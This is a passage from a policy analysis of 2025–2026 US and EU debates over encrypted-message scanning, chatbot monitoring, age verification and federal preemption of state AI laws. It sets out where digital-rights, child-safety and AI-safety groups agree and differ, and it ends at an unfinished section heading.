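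The main dispute is about the word "recklessly", which usually means that someone knew of a substantial risk and ignored it. The operator of an encrypted messaging app can assume that some users share abuse images but can't see which ones. EFF fears that a court could find the operator reckless for offering the app at all, and that companies would weaken their encryption to avoid liability.

The June text partly addresses this. A court could not hold a company liable solely because it used encryption or refused to weaken it. A company accused of knowingly or recklessly hosting material would also have a defence if it could not remove the material without compromising encryption. But a victim's lawyers could use the company's encryption as evidence of its motive or intent. The company would also have to prove its defence at trial, which Apple or Meta could afford but a small messaging service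 might not be able to.

The choice would be simpler for services without end-to-end encryption, because matching is a fairly cheap way for a company to show that it did not ignore the risk. The bill would therefore probably increase scanning on those services without requiring it. EPIC said in an undated statement that the bill would make providers scan, but it may have been describing an earlier version.

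The objections have slowed the bill. In November 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union and the Lawyers’ Committee for Civil Rights Under Law urged senators not to let it pass without a vote (*Civil Rights Organizations Oppose the Inclusion of a “Reckless” Standard*, 2025). Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, objected to the bill the following month. He said that he and Durbin had agreed on a different version in the previous Congress, which suggests that a compromise on encryption is possible (*Wyden Objects to Bill That Would Threaten Encryption*, 2025).

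Hawley announced in July 2026 that he had negotiated the bill into a package of amendments to the Senate's defence bill. The House version does not contain it. On 4 December, Mullin (2026) predicted in *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week's Defense Vote* that Congress would vote the following week on a final text that might include it.

### The European Union's proposal

European privacy law generally forbids companies to examine private messages, but a temporary exemption lets them look for CSAM if they choose. The exemption lapsed on 3 April 2026, and in July the EU restored it until 3 April 2028, excluding end-to-end encrypted messages (CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*). The exemption covers services such as Outlook, Gmail and Instagram, according to Kurier's *EU einig bei „Chatkontrolle“* (2026).

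The European Commission proposed a permanent law in May 2022. Its draft would have extended scanning to encrypted messages by checking them on users' devices. The European Parliament rejected that idea, and after years of negotiation so did the Council, which represents national governments (Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*).

The Council and Parliament still disagree about scanning unencrypted messages. The Council wants to make voluntary scanning permanent and drop compulsory scanning. Parliament wants compulsory orders, but only with a judge's approval, against particular users and for known material. Voluntary scanning could therefore affect more users, since a company that volunteers can scan everyone's messages. The Council worries that targeting individuals would uncover less abuse material than companies find now (Rudl (2026), in *EU-Staaten und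 Parlament weiter uneins*).

The talks have since returned to encryption. A document leaked on 1 December showed that Ireland, which chairs the Council's meetings, had proposed removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow on-device scanning. Negotiators hoped to finish on 8 December but had not settled the main points by 2 December, according to Reuter's *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (2026).

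### Monitoring chatbot conversations

When someone writes to ChatGPT, the message goes to OpenAI's servers, and the model has to process it to answer. OpenAI is a party to the conversation, whereas a company that runs a private messaging service only carries messages between other people, and scanning them adds a reader whom neither person chose. A chatbot company can therefore monitor conversations without weakening encryption or putting software on anyone's phone. The privacy question is what the company does next, such as keeping a record, showing the conversation to an employee or telling somebody else.

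Some chatbot laws already depend on monitoring. New York requires chatbots to detect and respond to users who express suicidal thoughts, BriefGlance reported, and California's SB 243 has a similar rule. Companies must recognise such messages to respond to them, so even a law without age checks can require a form of content scanning. By endorsing the CHATBOT Act, which gives parents access to children's chats, Encode and ARI have also accepted some oversight of what minors tell chatbots, without taking a side on monitoring private messages between people.

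Suicidal thoughts are probably much more common in chats than abuse images are in messages, so an equally accurate classifier would produce a smaller share of false flags. Suppose one chat message in 1,000 expresses suicidal thoughts, and a classifier catches them all but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Out of one billion messages, it would flag one million correctly and 999,000 wrongly, so about half its flags would be right.

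Whether that is good enough depends on what a flag leads to. Showing a helpline number to someone who doesn't need it does little harm. An alert to a parent could have helped Adam Raine's family, but in another family an alert could tell a hostile parent that their child is gay. A mistaken police visit could endanger someone who was only writing a crime novel. A company can set a low threshold for showing the helpline number and a much higher one for alerts and referrals, and have a person check the conversation before it sends either.

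OpenAI drew a similar distinction in August 2025, saying it might refer a user to the police if human reviewers found an imminent threat of serious harm to others, but was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. The next month it introduced alerts for parents who had linked their accounts to a teenager's.

AI safety advocates have their own reason to favour monitoring, though not age checks. To stop people from using its model to build a biological weapon, a company has to examine their requests. Real attempts are presumably very rare, so most flagged requests would come from students, researchers and novelists, as in the example of the billion messages. A digital-rights group might accept a chatbot that refuses such a request but object if the company reports the user to the police.

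## Where do digital-rights groups agree with the alliance, and where do they break with it?

Most digital-rights groups side with the alliance against federal preemption, and most oppose the age checks that some child-safety groups want. They disagree among themselves about how far the law should control chatbot design.

Four organisations besides EFF and EPIC have been prominent in these disputes. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) is the country's best-known civil-liberties group. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) works on technology policy in Washington. Fight for the Future runs online campaigns against surveillance and censorship, and Demand Progress organises coalition letters, often against large technology companies.

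The table shows where each group stands.

| Group | Federal preemption | Mandatory age checks | Design or liability rules for chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFF | Opposes overriding stronger state laws | Opposes | Accepts rules tailored to a specific harm, but opposes the Youth AI Privacy Act and the CHATBOT Act |
| EPIC | Opposes | Judges each law on its details | Supports the Youth AI Privacy Act |
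| ACLU | Opposes | Opposes | Not established for chatbots; opposes similar duties on online platforms |
| CDT | Not established | Opposes most, but accepts that the Constitution allows them for pornography | Supports the Youth AI Privacy Act, with changes |
| Fight for the Future | Opposes | Opposes | Not established for chatbots; opposes a duty of care for online platforms |
| Demand Progress | Opposes | Not established | Wants AI companies held accountable for harm to children |

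### Preemption

EPIC joined more than 140 organisations against the ten-year moratorium in 2025, and its executive director, Alan Butler, called the proposal "a gift to Big Tech". Since Trump's executive order that December, it has answered each new federal move within weeks, and sometimes within hours. Broadband Breakfast lists the main exchanges:

- On 12 December 2025, the day after Trump signed the order, Butler called it the opposite of what the country needed. He wrote three days later that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.
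- On 20 March 2026 the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC replied the same day that the plan was "light on protection".
- On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override conflicting state laws, such as Colorado's AI Act. EPIC told the agency on 31 July that it had no power to preempt state law.

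EPIC objects that, with these moves, the executive branch is trying to do what only Congress can do. That is a strong argument against an order or a policy statement, but it doesn't apply to a statute such as Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act.

EPIC has also defended the kind of rules that AI safety advocates want. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026 while Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department were challenging the original law in court. EPIC complained that the new version dropped important "safety and testing requirements".

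Demand Progress has done more to bring the groups together, organising a November 2025 letter from more than 250 organisations against putting preemption in the defence bill. Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025) quotes the signatories' warning that unregulated AI could harm children's privacy and civil rights, and help people attack infrastructure or make biological weapons.

More than 130 groups signed Demand Progress' next letter, *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), on 18 June 2026, against the draft that Obernolte and Trahan had just published under the name Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The sponsors said that states could still regulate how companies deploy AI, though not how they develop it. The signatories replied that this distinction would not work. If a state forbids chatbots from explaining how to build a bioweapon, they argued, the company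 has to train the model to refuse, and training is part of development. They made the same argument about models that generate child sexual abuse material and algorithms that deny loans because of race.

They also worried about the cost of finding out what the law meant. A state attorney general with a small budget might not sue a rich company if the case would begin with years of argument over the word "development".

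The signatories went too far in saying that almost any rule on an AI's behaviour could count as a rule on its development. A company can label a chatbot as non-human or show a helpline number without retraining the model. But their argument is sound for rules on dangerous knowledge, where AI companies themselves treat filters on a finished model as a weak last safeguard.

The digital-rights groups Fight for the Future, Access Now and Free Press Action signed the June letter on preemption, as did the Alliance for Secure AI, Common Sense Media and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE). But seven weeks earlier, Fight for the Future had attacked the GUARD Act, which NCOSE supports, as a "Trojan horse" for universal ID checks.

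EFF, EPIC, the ACLU and CDT are not among the signatories, but at least three of them have separately opposed preemption. The ACLU warned that the same draft could block state privacy rules, anti-discrimination requirements and "AI safety laws". EFF asked Congress not to use the defence bill, or any later bill, to override "stronger state AI laws". EFF's request is compatible with a federal minimum that states may exceed, which the June signatories also said they would accept.

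### Age checks

The ACLU and EFF object even to bills that do not explicitly require age checks. *Oppose the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act (KIDS Act)* (ACLU, 2026) urged the House to reject a package that included a version of the Kids Online Safety Act. The package placed duties on a platform if it knew "or should have known" that a user was a minor. A court would decide only afterwards what the platform should have known, so the ACLU reasoned that the only sure way to avoid liability was to check every user's age. The House passed the package within days.

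The Senate Commerce Committee took up its own set of bills on 5 August. EFF opposed four of them in *Concerns with the SCREEN Act, KOSA, the Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026). It was most critical of the SCREEN Act, which would require age checks for sexually explicit material. EFF said the bill, as introduced, could apply to a social network that hosted a single explicit item, whereas Texas's law covers only sites where such material makes up more than a third of the content. Sites would also have to check the age of anyone who arrived through a known VPN address. EFF would instead give every user the same privacy protections, so that companies don't need to know anyone's age.

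CDT made a narrower case to the committee. CADE's *Center for Democracy & Technology urges Senators to rethink approach* reports that CDT accepted that the Supreme Court allows age checks for adult content, but objected that the SCREEN Act would keep minors off whole platforms, such as Reddit. CDT called the CHATBOT Act less restrictive than the GUARD Act, but pointed out that a company would have to close accounts it knew belonged to minors without parental consent, while an adult misidentified as a minor would have no way to contest the decision.

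Fight for the Future (2026), which leads a coalition of more than 90 human-rights, reproductive-justice and LGBTQ groups against online ID checks, has used the strongest language. It said the GUARD Act would force anyone who ran a blog with a comment section to run ID checks. Neither version of the bill would do that, because both apply only to people who offer a chatbot. The group's criticism of how the original text would affect general chatbots was better founded, but Hawley's amendment removed that effect the next day.

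EPIC differs from the others. Its *Brief of Amicus Curiae Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2024), filed in the Supreme Court case on Texas's pornography law, supported neither side. The brief distinguished the rule a law applies to children from the method companies use to find out who is a child. It argued that a rule keeping children away from certain material restricts adults only if the method mistakes them for children or is so intrusive that they give up. EPIC therefore wanted courts to examine each method and ask for evidence that it deterred adults.

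EPIC is open to some laws that EFF would reject. It asked the Court, if it ruled against Texas, to leave states free to pass children's privacy and design laws that rely on some form of age assurance. A child-safety group that wants a carefully limited age check is more likely to persuade EPIC than EFF.

### Rules on how chatbots work

The Youth AI Privacy Act, introduced in March 2026 by Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, divides the digital-rights groups most clearly. It would stop chatbots from keeping an open-ended memory of a child's conversations, and would bar companies from profiling minors, advertising to them through a chatbot or training models on their personal data. It would also restrict features that keep children talking, such as rewards, unsolicited messages and the bubbles that make a chatbot appear to be typing. The bill would let states pass stronger laws.

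On 4 August the digital-rights group EPIC and 14 other organisations urged the Commerce Committee to approve the chatbot bill (EPIC, 2026). The signatories included two child-safety groups, Fairplay and Common Sense Media, and an AI safety group, the Alliance for Secure AI. CDT also supported the bill, but wanted changes to the test for whether a company knows that a user is a minor.

EFF asked the committee to reject the bill, although it liked the limits on what companies can do with chat logs and thought they should also protect adults. It objected to a clause that lets companies use minors' data to test for and address harm to users, which it considered vague enough to encourage more data collection. Supporters of the bill presented that clause as a safety exception. AI safety advocates have a particular reason to want such an exception, because a company that can't examine conversations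 can't easily learn how its model fails.

The committee approved the bill by voice vote but removed families' right to sue, according to EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026). EPIC still welcomed the vote and said the bill reflected many of the principles in its own model chatbot bill.

EPIC and EFF have also opposed each other in court over California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, which regulates online services that children are likely to use. EPIC (2025) defended the law against NetChoice, a technology trade association. EFF and CDT supported NetChoice's challenge, arguing in a brief (EFF, 2025) that the code's age-estimation requirement would block lawful speech and end anonymity.

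Encode broke most clearly with digital-rights groups over whether a language model's output is protected speech, rather than over age checks. Megan Garcia had sued Character.AI, and the company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. In March 2025 Encode, Design It For Us and the Young People's Alliance filed a brief against the company. According to Grigic's *TLPC Files Amicus Brief in First U.S. Case*, they argued that a language model's output should not count as speech because the model has no human intent and generates text by statistical methods. They feared that protecting it would prevent legislatures and courts from dealing with harms specific to such models.

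EFF and CDT took the opposite view in their own brief. EFF's *Chatbot Output Can Reflect Human Expression* (2025) explains that developers make expressive choices when they train a model, for example by rewarding answers that agree with the scientific consensus on climate change. Users also have a right to receive information. EFF warned that if chatbot output had no First Amendment protection, a government could ban chatbots that criticised it.

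EFF added that governments could still regulate chatbots if they tailored the rules to the harm. The two sides might agree on a particular rule, such as one on responding to suicidal users, while disagreeing about why it is constitutional. But if courts accepted Encode's broader argument, they would also lose a way to stop political censorship of AI, which is a lot to give up to make safety rules easier to defend.

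### What the Supreme Court decided about pornography

A Supreme Court ruling about pornography partly determines how far lawmakers may go in requiring age checks for chatbots. In 2023 Texas passed H.B. 1181, which requires age checks on pornography sites, and the industry sued. The Court upheld the law 6 to 3 in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* on 27 June 2025.

American courts use three main tests for laws that affect speech:

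- Strict scrutiny requires the government to use the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling interest. Few laws pass.
- Intermediate scrutiny requires a law to advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.
- Rational-basis review requires only a conceivable good reason. Almost every law passes.

Each court's ruling depended heavily on the test it applied. The trial judge applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law, in part because Texas could have encouraged parents to install filtering software instead. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, applied rational-basis review and allowed it. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, chose intermediate scrutiny, under which a state does not have to prefer filters just because they are less restrictive.

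Thomas reasoned that minors have no constitutional right to material that is obscene for them, so a state may keep it from them and may require proof of age to do so, as shops do. Adults have a right to see the material, but not to avoid an age check. He therefore treated the burden on adults as a side effect of a lawful restriction on minors, and did not apply strict scrutiny.

### Does the ruling reach chatbots?

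Thomas's argument depends on minors having no right to buy pornography. It does not transfer easily to a general chatbot, because minors do have a right to most of what a chatbot can tell them, including information about algebra, politics and contraception. In 2011 the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to a California law against selling violent video games to minors, and struck it down. A law requiring age checks for every chatbot would burden adults in order to keep minors from speech that is mostly lawful for minors too.

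The amended GUARD Act is easier to defend because it requires age checks only for AI companions. Where companions offer sexual role play, *Paxton* may apply directly. Otherwise, the government could argue that it is regulating a product feature, the simulated relationship, rather than any particular message. Courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny to laws that do not single out speech for its content. Opponents would answer that a simulated friendship consists entirely of words.

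The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, takes a much broader view of what states may require. Its *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* (2026) argues that chatbots are interactive services rather than public squares like social media, so states may require accounts, age verification and parental oversight. No appeals court has adopted that view of chatbots.

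Lower courts have said little about whether a chatbot's output is speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed, saying she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that Character.AI's output was speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive information. The case settled in January 2026, before an appeals court could consider the question. A Georgia judge applied ordinary defamation law to a false statement by ChatGPT about a radio host, without deciding whether the First Amendment covered chatbots in general. Dobson Santiago (2026), in *The Listener's First Amendment*, concludes that neither case settled the matter.

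Dobson Santiago would protect the user's right to receive a chatbot's words but let courts hold a company liable for how it designed the product. He admits that speech and design are hard to separate. The danger of a lawnmower without a blade guard has nothing to do with speech, but if a company builds a chatbot to hold a lonely teenager's attention with manipulative language, the defect is in the language. This problem affects every bill on companion chatbots, including those that don't require age checks.

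### The Texas app-store case

In December 2025 Judge Robert Pitman blocked an age-check law that reaches beyond pornography, Texas's App Store Accountability Act, about a week before it was due to take effect. The act's rules on age checks and parental consent cover both app downloads and purchases inside apps. Pitman compared it to a law requiring every bookstore to check customers' ages at the door and to ask for parental consent again when a teenager tried to buy a book, as quoted in Fox Rothschild's *Texas Federal Court Enjoins Texas App Store Accountability Act* (2025).

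On 4 June 2026 the Fifth Circuit lifted Pitman's injunction and indicated that Texas would probably win its appeal (Bloomberg Government, *Texas App Store Injunction Remains Blocked, Fifth Circuit Says*, 2026). On 6 July the Supreme Court declined to intervene (ABC News, *Supreme Court won't block state from enforcing age verification law*, 2026).

These orders, including the Supreme Court's refusal, decide only whether Texas may enforce the law while the case continues, not whether the law is constitutional. The Fifth Circuit had also already applied too lenient a test in *Paxton*. Still, app stores offer Bibles and calculators as well as dating apps, so a final victory for Texas would seriously weaken the claim that *Paxton* covers only pornography. Digital-rights groups can no longer assume that courts will stop such laws, which gives them more reason to fight the bills in Congress.

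### Industry and free-market groups

Technology companies' trade associations use many of the same arguments as digital-rights groups such as Fight for the Future. NetChoice (2026) told senators in April that the GUARD Act would create an "identity verification and surveillance regime". NetChoice's members include Amazon, Google and Meta, according to Biometric Update's *Opposition to California age verification law makes allies of big tech, non-profits*.

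Several free-market and technology-backed organisations joined NetChoice in a letter against another chatbot bill, the CHAT Act. According to R Street Institute's *Tech-backed think tanks join on letter opposing Senate chatbot bill*, they warned that hackers could steal users' ID scans and that the definition of a companion would cover ChatGPT and perhaps Siri. EFF made similar points about the GUARD Act. The letter's signatories also argued that compliance costs would protect large companies from small competitors.

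Digital-rights groups and Meta's trade association both make the argument about stolen IDs. That doesn't weaken the argument, but the two camps want different laws. EFF and CDT want a comprehensive privacy law that would restrict what companies do with everyone's data. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which shares several members with NetChoice, prefers to rely on parents and existing controls. CCIA's *Senate Commerce Committee to Markup Several Bills Aimed at Online Safety* criticised the Youth AI Privacy Act, the CHATBOT Act and the Kids Online Safety Act.

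Two letters sent a day apart in June 2026 also differed in what they opposed. A coalition led by the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, a free-market group, opposed tying a federal AI proposal to the Kids Online Safety Act and app-store age checks because it objected to the children's bills (Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Coalition Warns KOSA and ASAA Would Endanger Privacy and Enable Censorship* (2026)). The next day, Demand Progress and its co-signatories opposed a federal AI proposal itself because it would override state law. AI safety advocates looking for allies on preemption should therefore not treat all opponents of age checks as one camp.

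### Was there an alliance to lose?

AI safety advocates can lose digital-rights groups' support only if they had it in the first place, so it matters how those groups treated the advocates' main bills, three in particular. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. SB 53, which he signed a year later, and New York's RAISE Act rely more on transparency.

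| Bill | Recorded positions of the six groups |
|---|---|
| SB 1047 | No public position found |
| SB 53 | No endorsement or opposition found; Demand Progress commented on a federal version in June 2026 |
| RAISE Act | The same as for SB 53 |

The record shows no sign of a close partnership on catastrophic risk between these groups and AI safety advocates that child-safety ties could have broken. Gaps in the record don't prove that the groups were neutral, since some may have written to legislators or worked through state branches.

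Demand Progress and its co-signatories sympathized with the aims of SB 53 and RAISE. They called federal rules on audits and enforcement by state attorneys general "legitimate proposals", but complained that even with these the draft would not force any company to make its product safe. That complaint is closer to AI safety advocates' view than to a civil-liberties objection. Demand Progress Action also signed the September letter warning the Senate of catastrophic and possibly existential risks.

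None of the six groups appears to have cited an AI safety group's ties to child-safety campaigners as a reason for opposing a bill or refusing to cooperate. In its letter to the Commerce Committee, EFF criticises what the bills would do, not who supports them. But a group uneasy about such ties could decline to sign a letter without telling outsiders why.

AI safety advocates therefore stand to lose mostly a working partnership against preemption and Demand Progress's support on catastrophic risk. Both have lasted so far, even though Encode took the opposite side from EFF in Garcia's lawsuit and has endorsed the CHATBOT Act, which EFF and CDT oppose.

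## Can child-safety laws be exchanged for federal preemption?

The partnership against preemption could break up if Congress offered one partner a law it valued more than state AI laws. Child-safety groups are the most likely to get such an offer, because legislators in both parties want to vote to protect children.

### How the bargain works

The White House and many technology companies want Congress to override state AI laws, but they have lacked the votes. Most bills need the support of 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster, so preemption needs some Democratic votes. Jung (2026) argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that preemption will take a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of the federal government involved.

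Child-safety bills have support in both parties. The Senate version of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) had 76 co-sponsors in June, according to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026). If party leaders put KOSA and preemption in one bill, a senator who dislikes preemption can vote against it only by voting against KOSA too. If child-safety groups support the package, the remaining opponents lose the bereaved parents and many of their Republican allies.

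If Congress passed KOSA and voided state laws on AI development but exempted state laws that protect children, California would keep SB 243, its law on companion chatbots, but lose SB 53, which makes the largest developers publish safety plans. Child-safety groups would gain a federal law and keep their state one, while AI safety advocates would lose one of their main achievements and gain nothing. Digital-rights groups would lose any state AI rules that fell outside the exemption, and EFF and the ACLU would also see KOSA, which they oppose, become law.

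The exemption might be weaker than it looks, as child-safety groups found with the one Blackburn negotiated in 2025. Much also depends on whether the federal law sets a ceiling or a floor for the states. If Congress required chatbots to remind children to take a break every three hours, and a state required it every hour, a federal ceiling would void the state's rule, while a floor would let it stand.

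### Four proposals in 2026

On 20 March the White House published four pages of recommendations for a federal AI law. It asked Congress for "commercially reasonable, privacy protective, age-assurance requirements" and for features that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm among minors, according to Transformer's *The White House is trying to make AI a partisan issue again*. It also asked Congress to preempt state AI laws, create no new AI regulator, and avoid standards that could cause "excessive litigation". The last request would probably have limited families' ability to sue.

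The framework did not mention loss of control, biological weapons, reporting by developers of the most capable models, or most kinds of algorithmic discrimination. Transformer thought the White House had designed it to split the loose coalition worried about AI by giving Republicans the issues their voters cared about. Two days earlier, Blackburn had published her own draft, which included reporting requirements for frontier developers and would have phased out Section 230. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) called the White House's plan "230 on testosterone" because he thought it would shield AI companies as Section 230 shields platforms.

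The draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June offered AI safety advocates much more. In exchange for three years of preemption, it would have required transparency and incident reports from frontier developers, protected whistleblowers, and provided for independent organisations to verify safety (Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). It would also have formally established the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models.

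Supporters of the two causes responded differently. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said he appreciated the attempt but wanted states to keep leading. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft traded away existing and future child-safety, civil-rights and consumer laws "for nothing in return". Both remarks are in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Haworth's charge is unfair to the draft as a whole, which offered federal rules on the most capable models, but those rules would have done little for parents worried about companion chatbots.

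On 23 July, the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill drawn from that draft (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). Larger developers would have heavier duties, including risk-management plans and independent audits (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

The bill would also let a cabinet secretary restrict a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Each violation could bring a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be crimes (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026)). No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds. In return, according to Broadband Breakfast, the bill would limit state rules on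 developers, though states could still protect minors, apply general laws, regulate companies and people who use AI, and set rules for their own purchases.

The clearest attempt to trade child-safety laws for preemption began within days of the Obernolte–Trahan draft. Blackburn's spokesperson told Axios (*White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws*) that she was negotiating with the White House over a package that would combine preemption with the Senate version of KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and "age verification requirements". The NO FAKES Act would give people a property right in their voice and likeness that they could use against deepfakes. The spokesperson said the deal would not be "blanket pre-emption of all laws regulating AI or child safety", but did not say which laws it would preempt.

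That was a poor offer to AI safety advocates. Blackburn's March draft had covered frontier models, but her spokesperson's list did not. Even child-safety groups would have gotten mainly a social media law in exchange for giving up some state power over AI, although age verification might have applied to chatbots too.

The White House met with the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), the American Principles Project, the Ethics and Public Policy Center and the Rape, Abuse and Incest National Network. It met separately with companies that reportedly included Apple, Meta, Google and xAI. Zweifel-Keegan's *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption* names no AI safety or digital-rights group among those invited. Officials told the advocates they wanted a package that could pass both chambers, but would not say publicly which bills they supported.

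NCOSE attended, but that does not show it accepted the bargain, and in the same month it signed the letter Demand Progress organised against the Obernolte–Trahan draft. Still, some conservatives in the alliance had adopted the slogan "no preemption without protection", and Blackburn was offering protection. Her talks do not appear to have produced an agreed bill.

By September three other senators were negotiating a bill on catastrophic AI risk: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Their draft would have given AI developers a duty of care to design their most advanced models with the aim of preventing catastrophes. It would have let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, subject to a challenge in federal court, and it would have overridden state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*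 (Stan, 2026) summarises these terms from a Reuters report based on four sources, including two Senate aides. The senators had not published any text.

The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, still considered the bill the most likely route to federal action that year, but the talks had stopped by 29 September. Cruz said that without agreement a committee vote would have to wait until after the election, and added, "I'm frustrated by that" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

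The table shows what each constituency stood to gain and lose. The entries for the Blackburn talks and the Senate draft are less certain because they are based on descriptions rather than a text.

| Proposal | Child-safety groups | AI safety advocates | Digital-rights groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework, March | Gain age assurance and some duties on AI companies; may lose stricter state laws and some lawsuits | Gain nothing on catastrophic risk; lose state rules on frontier models | Gain a promise of privacy in age checks and limits on political censorship; lose state AI laws, including some on discrimination |
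| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June | Gain little; may lose state rules that affect how companies train models | Gain federal transparency, incident reports and outside verification; lose states' power to go further for three years | Gain whistleblower protection; may lose state privacy and discrimination rules |
| Blackburn talks, June | Gain the Senate's KOSA, deepfake rules and age verification; lose some state AI laws | Gain nothing that Blackburn's office listed; may lose state rules on frontier models | Gain nothing that most of them sought; lose some state AI laws and face new age checks |
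| Senate draft, September | Gain nothing reported; lose state chatbot laws unless the text exempts them | Gain a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models; lose state AI laws | Gain nothing reported; lose state AI laws |

Digital-rights groups fare worst, because none of the four packages seems to contain the general privacy law that EFF and the Center for Democracy & Technology want. The framework and the Blackburn package would also have added age checks. These groups therefore have the most consistent reasons to oppose preemption, which makes them useful partners for any other group that a deal might leave out.

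### What the Kids Online Safety Act would require

KOSA is the most valuable thing Congress could offer child-safety groups, but the House and Senate want different versions of it. Blackburn and Blumenthal's Senate bill would place a duty of care on social media platforms for harms to minors, including eating disorders, compulsive use, depression and anxiety.

The House put its own version into the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, a package that also covers online games, private messages and chatbots. Instead of a duty of care, this version would require platforms to have "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" against a shorter list of harms: threats of violence, sexual exploitation and abuse, drugs, gambling and financial deception.

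A platform might show a 14-year-old hundreds of videos about dieting after she watches one. Under the Senate version of KOSA, a regulator could ask whether the platform had designed its recommendations with reasonable care to prevent eating disorders. The House version would probably not apply, because its list does not include eating disorders or compulsive use. Both versions might apply if a stranger used the platform to sell her diet pills containing an illegal drug.

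Opponents of the duty of care say it would lead platforms to remove lawful speech. A cautious company might delete a support group for people recovering from anorexia because it could not easily tell the group from one that encouraged the illness. NetChoice, the technology trade association, preferred the House version for this reason, calling it "a real effort to improve" on the Senate's. It still considered the House version unconstitutional.

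Dropping the duty of care from the House package did not win EFF over. EFF's *The House Passed The KIDS Act* (McKinney, 2026) urges the Senate to reject the package. Mullin, also of EFF, concedes that the KOSA section disclaims any requirement to verify ages, but in a post on Techdirt's *kids act* page he agrees with the ACLU that the package would lead companies to check everyone's age.

The House negotiators made concessions on privacy and state law. They added data protections for children and teenagers and a register of data brokers, the companies that trade in personal information. They also changed the package's own preemption clause from a ceiling to a floor, so states could pass stricter children's laws. This reduced the risk of voiding state child-safety laws, which a federal child-safety law can do even without an AI provision attached. Fifteen children's and medical groups then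 supported the package, Roll Call reported.

On 29 June the House passed the package 267 to 117, 11 votes more than the two-thirds majority required under the fast procedure leaders had used (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). Blumenthal had already declared the House version "dead in the Senate" (MediaPost, 2026, *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill*). Blackburn said the duty of care was non-negotiable, and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, said the House text would help companies get lawsuits against them dismissed.

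A Senate committee unanimously approved the Senate version of KOSA on 5 August (Hagen 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). Shortly before the autumn recess, Blumenthal asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, did so. By October, members of both chambers were calling the duty of care a red line, according to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026).

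This makes the exchange harder. Negotiators would lose Blumenthal's and Blackburn's support if they offered the House version, and might lose the House's support if they offered the Senate version. Adding preemption would not resolve that dispute, and every state law the package threatened would give someone another reason to vote against it.

### After the midterms

Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). None of the four preemption proposals has become law. KOSA has not passed the full Senate in this Congress, and there is no sign that it is in the defence bill. Hawley and Durbin's STOP CSAM Act is in that bill. Mollenkamp reported in November that Durbin, who retires in January, had asked Congress to pass the defence bill partly because it includes the act.

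Democrats will control both chambers from January, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). Cruz will lose his power to decide what the Commerce Committee votes on, but President Trump will keep his veto, and most bills will still need 60 Senate votes. The White House could offer to sign a children's law in return for preemption, much as it did in June, but it would be bargaining with people less inclined to agree.

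The leading House proposal is also changing. The "floor preemption" Trahan called for in November would make the FRONTIER Act much easier for AI safety advocates to accept. But it would give companies less of the uniformity they want, so the White House would have less reason to trade for it.

A floor also requires somebody to decide which law is "more protective", as Broadband Breakfast points out. That may be hard even for laws on frontier models. A state might demand stricter audits than the federal law but give companies more time to report incidents. It would be harder still for laws on children's chatbots. NCOSE would probably consider a state law with compulsory age checks more protective than a federal law without them, while EFF would consider it less protective of everyone's privacy. If Congress wants to use a floor for chatbot laws, it needs to specify whose protection counts.

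### When AI safety advocates are offered the better deal

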